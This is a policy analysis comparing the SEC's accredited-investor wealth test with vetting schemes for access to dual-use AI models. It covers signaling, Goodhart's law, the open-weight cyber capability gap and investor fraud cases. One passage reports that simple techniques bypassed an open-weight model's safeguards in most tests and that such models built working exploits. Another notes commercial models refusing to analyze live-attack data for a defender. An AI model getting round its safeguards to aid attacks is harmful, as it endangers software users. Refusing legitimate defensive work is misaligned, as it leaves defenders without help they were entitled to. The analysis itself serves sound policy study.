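| 1 | 0.1 on average | 1,000 | 1,111 | 1 in 90,000 |
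| 20 | 2 | 998 | 55 | 1 in 4,492 |
| 200 | 20 | 980 | 5.4 | 1 in 442 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.4 | 1 in 37 |

Although the checks are equally accurate in every row, they turn away more than a thousand honest people for each attacker they stop when only one applicant is malicious, and more attackers than honest people when 2,000 are. Developers can't observe the base rate directly, because an undetected malicious applicant looks like an honest one. The rate can also change with the product, since a more powerful hacking tool will probably attract more attackers.

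Whether 2 malicious users among 8,984 is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do. With one malicious user for every 4,491 honest ones, the program does more good than harm if the average malicious user causes less than 4,491 times as much harm as the average honest user does good. Many hacking tools might meet that standard, but a tool that could help someone start a pandemic might not. That is a reason to demand much stronger evidence from applicants in biology.

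A second check can help a lot if it catches malicious applicants whom the original checks miss. If it also admits 90 percent of honest and 10 percent of malicious applicants, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original checks, the odds that an admitted applicant is malicious fall by another factor of nine. The program would then admit about 8,084 honest people and, on average, 0.2 malicious ones. In practice the mistakes often coincide. An attacker with a front company can produce a business registration, a work email address and an employer's reference, so a developer that asks for all three learns little more than it would from one.

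In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that developers require identity checks or certificates before a model answers dual-use questions. Wybitul assumes, without testing it, that developers can make verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries" while honest users can still complete it.

### When a credential separates honest people from attackers

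Economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a credential can separate two kinds of people who look alike. In his simplest example, employers cannot tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive workers, who are worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker one half, perhaps because the productive worker learns faster.

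Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get the education, while a productive worker does because the same raise costs them only 0.75. Employers can then tell the workers apart by their education. This works only because education costs the less productive worker more. If it cost both the same, either both would get it or neither would.

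Both kinds of worker in Spence's example gain the same amount from higher pay. Access to a hacking model may be worth far more to an attacker than to an honest user, which makes the two harder to separate. A volunteer who maintains free software might earn nothing from access, while a ransomware gang might earn millions. A useful requirement has to be a burden that access is worth to the honest applicant but not to the attacker. A $10,000 fee would do the reverse, because the volunteer would give up and the gang would pay.

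A wealth threshold has a similar problem, because it costs nothing extra for people who are already rich, including successful criminals and hackers with government funding. Many students and volunteers could not afford it. Money would be better evidence if the applicant could lose it. A developer could ask for a deposit, return it to honest users, and keep it if the user misused the model. An attacker would then have to weigh the gain from an attack against the chance of losing the deposit. But a deposit large enough to worry a ransomware gang would exclude most individuals.

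Passing an exam takes time and effort, and how much depends on ability. An exam can therefore separate competent investors from incompetent ones, much as education does in Spence's example. But it is no harder for a dishonest person than for an honest person of equal ability, and a talented criminal may find an offensive-security exam easier than the average defender does.

A license that a board can revoke is more promising, because misuse puts it at risk. If a license is worth $1 million in future earnings and misuse carries a 5 percent chance of losing it, the expected loss is $50,000. That would deter someone who cares only about money from an attack worth $20,000, but not from one worth $200,000. An honest license holder faces almost no risk beyond a false accusation. The threat of revocation would do little to deter someone using another person's license, an intelligence officer whose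 government will support them anyway, or a person who wants to cause mass harm and doesn't expect to work again.

Identity checks work in a similar way. Wybitul puts their price at less than $2 per user, which would not stop anyone. But applying under a real name leaves a record that investigators can use, which deters attackers much more than honest applicants. This deterrent disappears if the attacker can use someone else's identity.

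### How published criteria lose their value

A credential may separate honest applicants from malicious ones well only because attackers have had no reason to get it. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and a developer admits anyone with a recent credit in the CVE list, which Anthropic already accepts from established security firms. If 30 percent of honest applicants and 5 percent of malicious ones have a credit before the developer announces the rule, it would admit 2,994 honest people and 1 malicious person.

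Once the developer publishes the rule, attackers can report a minor flaw to earn a credit. If 12 of the 20 do so, the program admits 2,994 honest people and 12 malicious ones. The malicious share is then about 1 in 250, twice as high as with no check at all. A developer that had tested the credential on past data would have expected 1 in 2,995. The credential's accuracy could decline less than this in practice, because publishing the rule would also prompt more honest people to earn a credit. A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

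How quickly a criterion loses value depends on how hard it is to meet. An attacker can buy a security key in an afternoon. The recent client work that Anthropic requires of small security firms would take more time or money to fake. Building a record of reporting serious flaws over many years is harder still, because the attacker would have to help fix a lot of software.

Developers can slow the decline by keeping some criteria secret. OpenAI refuses to explain which checks led to a rejection, which makes it harder for attackers to correct their mistakes but also keeps honest applicants from correcting theirs. The SEC has less reason to hide its exact thresholds, because an investor who fakes their wealth mainly risks their own savings.

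### The limit set by models anyone can download

An attacker can avoid the gate by stealing an approved user's account or by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. However strict the gate is, the attacker loses no more than they would by switching to the best of these alternatives. Suppose a convincing false application costs $20,000, while an open-weight model could do the same job for $1,000. The gate then adds at most $1,000 to the attacker's costs. If the open-weight model is less capable, the attacker also loses the abilities it lacks.

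In hacking, that alternative is usually several months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. It estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, where AISI had fewer tests, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also places the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

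A few months can greatly change what an attacker can do. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

By September an open-weight model had closed much of that gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete working exploits by itself. That was about five months after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the same ability. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for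 Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside researchers also found that the model had strong abilities. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, published by the research organization Epoch AI, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Later estimates of the gap are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that a model whose weights came out in November matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

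These figures compare release dates, so they don't show exactly how long a gate delays an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that attackers also need time to switch models and prepare attacks, and that defenders need time to respond. Price is unlikely to stop attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it resembled.

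Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are already so useful for attacks that restricting closed ones no longer matters. This argument is more convincing for older models than for the newest ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had restricted in June, failed every time. A gate around the newest models therefore still denies attackers abilities they can't get from a download, and defenders can use the delay. According to Fasano and colleagues, companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though these discoveries protect users only once the flaws are fixed.

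The limit moves as open-weight models improve, so a requirement can stop being useful. Strict vetting for the abilities Mythos Preview had in April made it harder for attackers to get them that spring. By December the same vetting would mostly inconvenience honest users, some of whom already go elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how commercial models refused to analyze material from a live attack for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

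The evidence for biology is thinner and doesn't provide a comparable estimate in months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent general tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a much narrower gap from August 2025, when OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a single test of practical biological knowledge. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, however, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level for biology.

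More recent biology results measure different things. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that open-weight models performed worse than closed ones on routine data analysis, which is not a test of dangerous abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how many months of protection a gate around a new hacking model might provide, but has much less evidence for making that estimate for a biology model.

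Some attackers might also get the restricted model itself without applying. Anthropic judged that a well-resourced government that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights.

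## Using wealth as a test of competence

People who meet the accredited-investor thresholds know more about investing, on average, than people who don't. But the difference is modest, and the oldest accredited investors score below much younger people who don't qualify. The dollar thresholds have stayed the same since the 1980s, so the share of households that qualify is now about ten times what it was at first.

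### What happened to a fixed threshold

Congress requires the SEC to review the definition for individuals every four years, and the SEC (2023) released its third review in December 2023. The number of households that qualified grew from 1.51 million in 1983 to 24.3 million in 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023). Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, report that this was a rise from 1.8 percent to 18.5 percent of all households. The share grew even though the net worth test became stricter in 2011, when it stopped counting the investor's main home.

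The SEC's staff expected this growth to continue, and estimated that 31 percent of households would qualify by 2032 if the thresholds stayed fixed, according to the law firm Dorsey (2023). The same review projected that nearly half of households would qualify within 20 years, according to Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag*.

The review attributes the growth mostly to inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had estimated the effect ten years earlier. Adjusting the net worth threshold for inflation, to about $2.3 million, would have cut the number of qualifying households from 8.5 million to 3.7 million, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO: Accredited investors should work with advisers*. Even 3.7 million is more than double the 1983 figure, so population growth and real gains in wealth must also have contributed.

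Retirement savings also help households pass the net worth test. Finke and Guo, in *The Unsophisticated "Sophisticated"*, point out that earlier generations of retirees often had pensions, while today's retirees have savings accounts. Suppose a retired teacher receives a pension of $50,000 a year, and a retired engineer draws the same income from a retirement account worth $1.2 million. The engineer qualifies and the teacher probably doesn't, although neither necessarily knows more about investing. Leaving out retirement accounts would have reduced the share of households passing the test in 2022 from 12.5 percent to 8.8 percent.

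Carman and colleagues also surveyed 6,392 people in January 2024 and found that 12.6 percent of individuals qualified. The 2022 figure counts households, so the difference doesn't show that the pool has shrunk. A household of four people who each earn $75,000 can look like one person earning $300,000, even though none of the four qualifies. The new survey also covered three years of income, as the legal test does, while the older data covered only one.

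The SEC's accredited investor rule now admits almost a fifth of households because it set its limit in dollars and nobody updated the figure, not because the SEC decided that so many could fend for themselves. It is harder to say whether the people it admits have become less competent, since the available studies test only recent investors, not those who qualified in 1983.

### Whether accredited investors know more

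Carman and colleagues compared accredited investors with people who had investments but did not qualify as accredited, and people who had no investments. They used short quizzes on mutual funds, basic finance (interest, inflation and risk), and probability.

| Average number of correct answers | Accredited investors | Other investors | People with no investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds (11 questions) | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
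| Basic finance (3 questions) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Probability (3 questions) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Accredited investors did better on all three quizzes, but they averaged only just over half marks on the mutual fund quiz. Scores also varied widely within each group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accredited investor would beat a randomly chosen non-accredited investor on the mutual fund quiz about 70 percent of the time. The advantage would be much smaller on the probability quiz.

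Many knowledgeable people also fail the wealth test. Under the same bell-curve assumption, between a fifth and a quarter of the other investors know at least as much about mutual funds as the average accredited investor. The survey's averages imply that there are about five times as many of these other investors, so the test excludes roughly twice as many people with that level of knowledge as it admits, even though accredited investors know more on average.

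These quizzes imperfectly measure the competence relevant to the law. Someone may know how mutual fund fees work and still misjudge a startup's accounts. Only 4.3 percent of the accredited investors reported owning private securities, so most of the scores come from people who could buy them but reported owning none. Accredited investors were also more likely than other investors to say that someone had once persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return (16.6 percent against 10.1 percent). Some of them may have meant an ordinary savings product, and people with more money probably hear more sales pitches, but accredited investors' greater knowledge did not obviously protect them.

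### How the proxy fails in old age

Finke and Guo tested whether wealth still indicates knowledge late in life, continuing work they had begun with Chris Browning. They mainly used the Consumer Finance Monthly, a national Ohio State University survey that included 16 questions on saving, borrowing, insurance and investing. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Age | Accredited | Not accredited |
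|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 78.4 | 60.4 |
| 65–69 | 75.9 | 58.7 |
| 70–74 | 70.6 | 50.4 |
| 75–79 | 65.0 | 43.3 |
| 80 and over | 45.7 | 31.4 |

Accredited people scored higher at every age, so wealth remained a useful sign of competence among people of the same age. But the rule ignores age. It admits an 85-year-old with $1 million and refuses a 62-year-old with $500,000, although the share of questions answered correctly was about 15 percentage points higher among people like the 62-year-old.

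A second survey, the Health and Retirement Study, had a similar result with seven different questions. Accredited people aged 80 and over got 57.1 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for people aged 60 to 64 who did not qualify. Both results depend on very few accredited people aged 80 and over. The percentages in the paper imply that there were about 32 in the first survey and 15 in the second.

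Finke and Guo also state that accredited people over 80 are more than 80 percent "less likely" to have high scores than unaccredited people aged 60 to 64. That figure compares odds, not probabilities, and they calculated it after adjusting for education, home ownership and other traits. A test of wealth alone doesn't adjust for those traits, so the unadjusted averages better show whom it would admit.

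Larger samples support the decline with age, though not its exact size among the wealthy. In *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy*, Finke, Howe and Huston (2017) found that scores fall steadily after 60, at nearly the same rate among stockowners and college graduates as among others. Investment results also seem to worsen with age. Korniotis and Kumar (2011), cited in Finke and Guo, found that investors over 70 earned about 3 percent less than younger ones after accounting for risk, and that the shortfall was about 5 percent among wealthier older investors. Neither study isolates accredited investors or private offerings.

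People aged 80 and over made up about 11 percent of accredited households in 2016, so most accredited investors are not in the age group where wealth fails as a proxy for competence. Still, a wealth test can't easily correct this failure, because a person's judgment can decline while their account balance keeps growing.

### How well the defenses of the threshold hold up

Defenders of the wealth test point out that it is objective and takes little effort to apply. Under the SEC's Rule 146, which preceded Regulation D, sellers were expected to have reasonable grounds for believing that a buyer, or the buyer's representative, understood the investment. With a fixed threshold, sellers don't have to make that judgment, and buyers seem to find the threshold easy to apply. When Carman and colleagues surveyed people about whether they qualified, no more than 5 percent answered "don't know" to most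 of the questions.

This is a strong argument against returning to case-by-case judgment, but a weaker one against a standard exam. Finke and Guo expected an exam to discourage investment and to be far harder to create and run than a wealth test. But the $100 exam that FINRA may develop would cost little compared with the sums people usually put into private offerings, and it would give a clear pass or fail.

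Another defense is that wealthy people can survive a loss even if they misjudge an investment. Accredited investors report greater financial security, averaging 64.6 on a federal financial well-being scale of 0 to 100, compared with 55.1 for other investors. But the rule measures what people own, not how much they put at risk. An investor with $1.1 million can put all of it into a single startup, while one with $900,000 usually can't buy $5,000 of shares in the same company.

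Much of the qualifying wealth is also money that people will need to live on. When Carman and colleagues left out retirement accounts, the share of individuals who qualified fell from 12.6 percent to 9.4 percent. About a quarter of accredited investors therefore qualify only because of their retirement savings. A 70-year-old who loses those savings has little time to earn them back.

Defenders also argue that wealthy people can hire someone who understands the investment. Accredited investors are more likely than other investors to use a financial professional for investment decisions (45.3 percent compared with 19.0 percent), but more than half still decide without one. The adviser may also have a conflict of interest. Finke and Guo warn that brokers push some poor investments hard because the commissions are high, and they cite research showing that firms employing more advisers with misconduct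 records are concentrated in areas where many residents are over 65.

### Proposed replacements for the wealth test

In *Alternative Criteria for Qualifying As An Accredited Investor Should Be Considered* (2013), GAO considered several alternatives to the existing criteria after consulting 27 people who worked or invested in the market. Many of them thought net worth was the most important existing criterion, and two said it indicated investment knowledge better than income did. Thirteen thought raising the net worth threshold would protect investors better, 12 expected no effect, and two thought it would weaken protection.

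GAO recommended that the SEC consider two other criteria, the applicant's liquid investments and the use of a registered adviser. Liquid investments are assets the owner can sell quickly, such as listed shares. A farmer with $2 million in land may have little cash to fall back on, so counting only liquid investments would better test whether someone can absorb a loss, but it would not test knowledge.

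One argument for the wealth test is that wealthy people can hire help, and a rule could require them to do so. Finke and Guo suggest that people over 80 should lose accredited status unless they work with an adviser who has a legal duty to act in their interest. The House bill on professional advice would cover investors of any age and accept advice from broker-dealers as well as investment advisers, according to Almazora (2026), in *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*. Brokers often earn commissions on what they sell, so the person whose advice qualifies the buyer might profit from the sale.

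An exam measures knowledge most directly, and support for one has grown. Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, reported on November 30 that Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, had published an article in favor of changing the rule. A company like Robinhood could gain many customers from the change. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, would accept an exam but wants candidates to have practical experience too. It opposes letting ordinary investors qualify by passing the Securities Industry Essentials exam, which is designed for people starting work in the industry.

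A FINRA pass would remain valid for ten years, which seems especially long for older candidates. In the Consumer Finance Monthly survey, accredited people aged 80 and over scored 19 points lower than those aged 75 to 79. The survey didn't follow the same people as they aged, but a shorter period for older candidates would be a simple precaution.

Investing experience is easier to document than knowledge, but it is probably a weaker sign of competence. Finke and Guo found that people over 60 who owned stocks or mutual funds scored about 6 points higher on the 16 questions than otherwise similar people who did not. A college degree was associated with a difference of almost 15 points. Someone who has bought ten poor investments also has experience, but may have learned nothing from them.

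Capping how much people can invest would limit their losses without measuring their competence. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests to the agency, considered this in 2025. Financial Planning's *SEC advisory panel resists push to update investor criteria* reported that committee member Andrea Seidt criticized the existing "all-or-nothing approach." The committee did not recommend fully opening private markets to unsophisticated investors. According to AltsWire, if policymakers expanded access anyway, the committee wanted eligibility to depend on credentials or an exam. It also suggested limiting people who weren't wealthy to, for example, 10 percent of their income or net worth. Someone earning $80,000 could then invest up to $8,000, and losing it would be unlikely to ruin them.

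Orcutt's proposal to let people waive their protection also avoids measuring competence. It leaves the decision to buyers, which works only if they know their own limits. Finke and Guo report that older people don't seem to notice their financial skills declining, so the people who most need the protection may be quite willing to waive it. According to ThinkAdvisor (2013), GAO rejected the related idea of letting investors certify themselves because it was unworkable.

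### Spending and company size as tests for AI access

An AI developer could easily set a minimum for spending or company size, because it already has its customers' billing records. The SEC once used a spending test. Its Rule 242, which came before Regulation D, accredited any individual who bought at least $100,000 of a company's securities. Finke and Guo explain that the rule assumed such a large buyer would have enough bargaining power to demand whatever information they needed. Critics objected that it excluded sophisticated people who invested less, and the SEC added income and net worth tests in response.

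A large customer's bargaining power is a reason for caution in granting AI access, because a developer that earns $10 million a year from a company has a financial reason to overlook its weak security or delay suspending its account. Spending is also a poor measure of skill. A retailer could spend $100,000 a year on a customer service chatbot without employing anyone who knows how to test a network, while a three-person security firm might do valuable work while spending only $5,000.

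The kind of customer who passes a spending threshold would probably change faster than the kind of investor who qualified under the accredited-investor rule did. If the developer halved its prices, a customer doing the same work would spend half as much and might lose access. If companies began using AI for many more routine tasks, thousands could pass the threshold without becoming any better at security. Adjusting for general inflation would fix neither problem. A developer that used such a threshold would need to check regularly who was passing it and why.

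Company size may be a somewhat better test of competence than wealth, since larger companies can afford security staff, much as wealthier investors can afford advisers. But fewer than half of accredited investors use an adviser for investment decisions, which is a reason to ask companies about their security staff directly. Anthropic does this for Red Team Access by requiring a company to name its team and document the testers' skills. Small firms also greatly outnumber large ones, so a size rule could exclude most of the competent firms even if large firms were more competent on average.

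The argument about bearing losses applies only when a developer wants someone to pay for harm to others. The developer could then require insurance for a stated amount and raise that amount for riskier capabilities, much as an investment limit ties the money at stake to the investor's means. Companies would qualify based on their insurance rather than their size.

A company's competence can also decline while its revenue keeps growing. If the five people who run its security team resign, its size and spending may look the same the next day. An approval that depends on those five people should lapse or trigger a new review when they leave.

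## Fraud losses among investors who qualified

Meeting the wealth test for accredited investors doesn't keep people safe from fraud, and fraudsters have taken very large sums from those who qualified. GPB Capital, a New York fund manager, marketed its funds only to accredited investors and raised over $1.7 billion from about 17,000 people before the SEC accused it of fraud. It's unclear from such cases whether accredited investors lose more or less to fraud than other people would in the same market, partly because officials rarely report which victims qualified.

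### Madoff's victims

Bernard Madoff ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying earlier investors with money from later ones and calling the payments profit. He pleaded guilty to 11 federal felonies in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. The Justice Department has since paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries, covering 93.71 percent of their losses. It announced the final round of payments about 16 years after his arrest.

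About $3.9 billion of that money came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, a Madoff investor, and from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Victims of most frauds can't expect to recover money from anyone so rich.

The Justice Department describes most of the victims as small investors who lost less than $500,000, but it doesn't break the total down into individuals and institutions or count those who met the wealth test. *Final Bernie Madoff Fund payouts made* (Dan's Papers, 2025) lists individuals, charities, pension funds and hedge funds, also without numbers. The size of a loss doesn't show whether the victim met the test, since a retiree worth $1.2 million and a couple with savings of $450,000 could each have given Madoff $400,000.

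Madoff's fraud is also an imperfect test of the accredited-investor rule because he ran an investment advisory business, whose clients don't have to be accredited. Still, hedge funds employ professionals to choose investments, so Madoff evidently deceived people with far more expertise than the rule requires.

### GPB Capital

GPB is a closer test. From 2013 to mid-2018 it sold stakes in partnerships that owned car dealerships, waste companies and other private businesses. The South Carolina Attorney General (2021) described these sales as unregistered private placements marketed to accredited investors, and according to NASAA, GPB targeted only those investors.

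GPB paid its investors 8 percent a year. The SEC (2021) accused its owner, David Gentile, and Jeffry Schneider, whose firm marketed the funds, of lying about where that money came from. They allegedly told investors that the businesses had earned all of it, when part of it was the investors' own money.

Suppose an investor puts in $100,000, the businesses earn $5,000 on it in a year, and the fund pays the investor $8,000. The other $3,000 has to come from money that investors supplied. The investor receives the full payment on time and concludes that the businesses are doing well. Reading the accounts might not have helped, because the SEC also accused GPB of manipulating its financial statements to make the funds' income look closer to the amount needed for the payments.

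In August 2024 a federal jury convicted Gentile and Schneider of fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York said they defrauded more than 10,000 people. That is lower than the SEC's figure, probably because the criminal charges concerned only three of the funds. In May 2025 a judge sentenced Gentile to seven years in prison. President Trump commuted the sentence that November, days after Gentile reported to prison (Boak, Associated Press, 2025), but the commutation did not overturn his conviction.

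The jury convicted the two men of misrepresenting the source of GPB's payments to investors. A White House official later defended GPB by saying that it had made the payments regularly, unlike similar companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Senators rebuke White House's leniency towards GPB's founder, David Gentile*.

GPB's investors waited years to get any money back. The funds stopped making payments in 2018, and in April 2025 a judge approved an initial distribution of $400 million to investors in three of them, as InvestmentNews' *Judge OKs release of $400 million to besieged GPB investors* reported. This was about 22 percent of the $1.8 billion investors had put into GPB's funds. InvestmentNews' *Convicted of fraud, GPB executives object to plans to return money* (2025) reported that the court-appointed receiver expected some investors to recover nothing.

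If GPB sold only to the people it targeted, nearly all of its 17,000 investors were individuals who at least claimed to meet the wealth test. Regulators did not report in their announcements how many actually met it. The SEC counted only retail investors, so its figure excludes any institutions that also invested. About 4,000 of the 17,000 were seniors, according to Financial Advisor, and they had less time to earn back what they lost. GPB also sold through brokerage firms, and the licensed professionals involved did not protect these buyers.

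### More recent cases

*SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) summarizes several more large Ponzi cases that the SEC brought in the year to September 2026. The SEC has yet to prove these accusations. The table compares three of the cases with GPB and with Prosperity Partners, a Maryland case that NASAA (2025) describes in its yearly enforcement report. Dividing the money raised by the number of investors gives a rough average investment per person in each case.

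| Case | Status | Investors | Money raised | Average per investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPB Capital | Convictions in 2024, sentencing in 2025 | About 17,000 | Over $1.7 billion | $100,000 |
| Goliath Ventures | SEC charges | Over 1,300 | At least $425 million | $327,000 |
| AKL Transport | SEC charges | About 765 | At least $127 million | $166,000 |
| Scheme aimed at Orthodox Jewish communities in New Jersey and New York | SEC charges | Over 87 | About $47 million | $540,000 |
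| Prosperity Partners | Settlement with Maryland in 2024 | At least 585 | At least $25 million | $43,000 |

People who can invest $540,000 are often rich enough to be accredited, but Randall doesn't report whether the investors in the three SEC cases were. In the Maryland case, NASAA reports that none of the 585 investors was accredited. They came from Nigerian and Cameroonian immigrant communities, and the company promised them 6 percent a month, enough to double an investor's money in a year if they reinvested the returns. The company ignored the rules on whom it could sell to, and the accredited-investor rule keeps people out of risky private offerings only when the seller obeys it.

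### Whom Ponzi schemers look for

Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015), in *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, studied 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. Most were much smaller than Madoff's. The median number of investors was 150, and the median sum raised was $14.7 million. In a typical scheme, investors put in about $88,000 each.

The researchers used the SEC's court filings and press releases to classify the victims. About 17 percent of the schemes involved elderly people, 11 percent the fraudster's family or friends, 10 percent people who shared the fraudster's religion, and 7 percent people of the same ethnic background. The true shares may be higher, since the SEC has no duty to mention such ties. The researchers did not classify victims by wealth, so we can't tell from their data whether accredited investors are more common among victims than among investors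 generally.

Schemes that used these personal ties or targeted the elderly lasted longer before the SEC stepped in. Fraudsters who paid other people to recruit investors raised about 60 percent more money than those who didn't, after accounting for other features of the scheme. That estimate is rough, because all the features together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the sums raised.

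These results suggest that many victims relied on trust instead of checking the investment. Someone who understands bonds well may still not ask for audited accounts when a friend from church recommends a fund. Neither a wealth test nor an exam on financial products measures this tendency to trust without checking.

Many of the fraudsters also seem to have ignored the rules for private offerings. About 29 percent of the schemes used mass media and 26 percent used websites, at a time when US rules generally barred private offerings from advertising. So their victims may include many people the accredited-investor rule was meant to exclude.

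WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008, took about 100 million euros from more than 10,000 people. The evidence on it is unusually detailed because academics could study more than 53,000 pages of police documents. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016), the victims included chief executives, professional athletes and a military commander. A senior position evidently didn't protect them, though these few examples don't show how common such people were among the victims.

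### What state regulators' figures cover

State regulators reported 152 investigations and 47 enforcement actions involving private offerings under Rule 506(b) in 2024, according to NASAA's 2025 report. The 47 actions were about 4 percent of the 1,183 they brought that year. They also brought 65 over promissory notes (written promises to repay a loan) and 51 over stocks. NASAA's *Enforcement Statistics*, which summarizes the 2026 report, gives totals of 9,044 investigations and 1,036 actions for 2025 but no separate figure for private offerings.

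These numbers don't show that private offerings are safer than promissory notes, because they don't include the total number of each offered that year, including the honest ones. NASAA also doesn't break down the 47 actions by type of buyer, and some may have been for violations other than fraud.

The totals also depend on what regulators choose to pursue. Randall reports that state actions against brokerage firms rose 66 percent between 2024 and 2025. Misconduct by brokers is unlikely to have risen that much in a year, and part of the increase may have come from a joint investigation by several states into high commissions on small trades.

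### Fraud victims who knew more about investing

The *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) found that victims of investment fraud knew more about investing than other people, although the research team had expected them to know less. This weakens the case for testing investors' knowledge as a way to reduce fraud losses. Psychologist Anthony Pratkanis and four colleagues led the study, and the NASD Investor Education Foundation funded it. NASD was the brokerage regulator that later became FINRA.

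The team surveyed 150 randomly selected people over 45 who were not fraud victims, and 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud. It confirmed that each victim had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost more than $1 million. The percentages in the report imply that 71 were victims of investment fraud and 94 of lottery fraud. Everyone answered the same eight questions on financial knowledge, and the table shows the percentage who answered each correctly.

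| Question | Non-victims (150) | Likely active investors among them (73) | Investment-fraud victims (71) | Lottery-fraud victims (94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the annual percentage rate the most important thing to compare in credit card offers? (Yes) | 49 | 38 | 49 | 51 |
| Which investment returned the most over 40 years? (Stocks) | 33 | 45 | 58 | 13 |
| Does compound interest pay interest on interest? (Yes) | 61 | 75 | 73 | 60 |
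| What does diversification do to the risk of losing money? (Reduces it) | 29 | 38 | 34 | 10 |
| Do mutual funds guarantee a rate of return? (No) | 39 | 55 | 73 | 31 |
| Are no-load mutual funds free of all fees? (No) | 21 | 23 | 45 | 37 |
| What happens to bond prices when interest rates rise? (They fall) | 27 | 36 | 54 | 6 |
| Which matters more in choosing a loan, the interest rate or the monthly payment? (The rate) | 69 | 75 | 76 | 45 |
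| Average | 41 | 48 | 58 | 32 |

Investment-fraud victims answered an average of 4.6 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 3.3 for non-victims. One passage in the report gives the difference as almost 27 percentage points, but the report's table shows just under 17.

Many of the non-victims may have scored poorly because they didn't invest at all, so the team picked out 73 who were probably active investors. Each met at least two of five conditions: consulting a financial planner, consulting a stockbroker, having a retirement plan beyond Social Security, holding a college degree, and earning more than $75,000. They averaged 3.9 correct answers, still fewer than the victims. But if the two groups really knew the same amount, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5 percent standard.

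Only a third of the investment-fraud victims knew that diversification reduces risk. That was slightly fewer than among the likely active investors, though with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the eight facts, this may be the most useful for limiting the damage from fraud, since someone who spreads their savings across ten investments won't lose everything if one is fake.

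There are several reasons not to conclude that knowledge makes people easier to defraud:

- About 69 percent of the investment-fraud victims had a college degree, compared with 37 percent of non-victims. Fraudsters may simply have called better-educated people more often because they tend to have more money.
- The victims came from lists that were not random samples, so they may differ from victims who never came to anyone's attention.
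- About 78 percent of the non-victims whom the team contacted refused to take part, compared with 50 percent of the investment-fraud victims.
- The survey took place after the fraud, and some victims may have learned about investing because they had lost money.

The team did not record whether anyone met the accredited-investor thresholds, and the frauds were not all private offerings.

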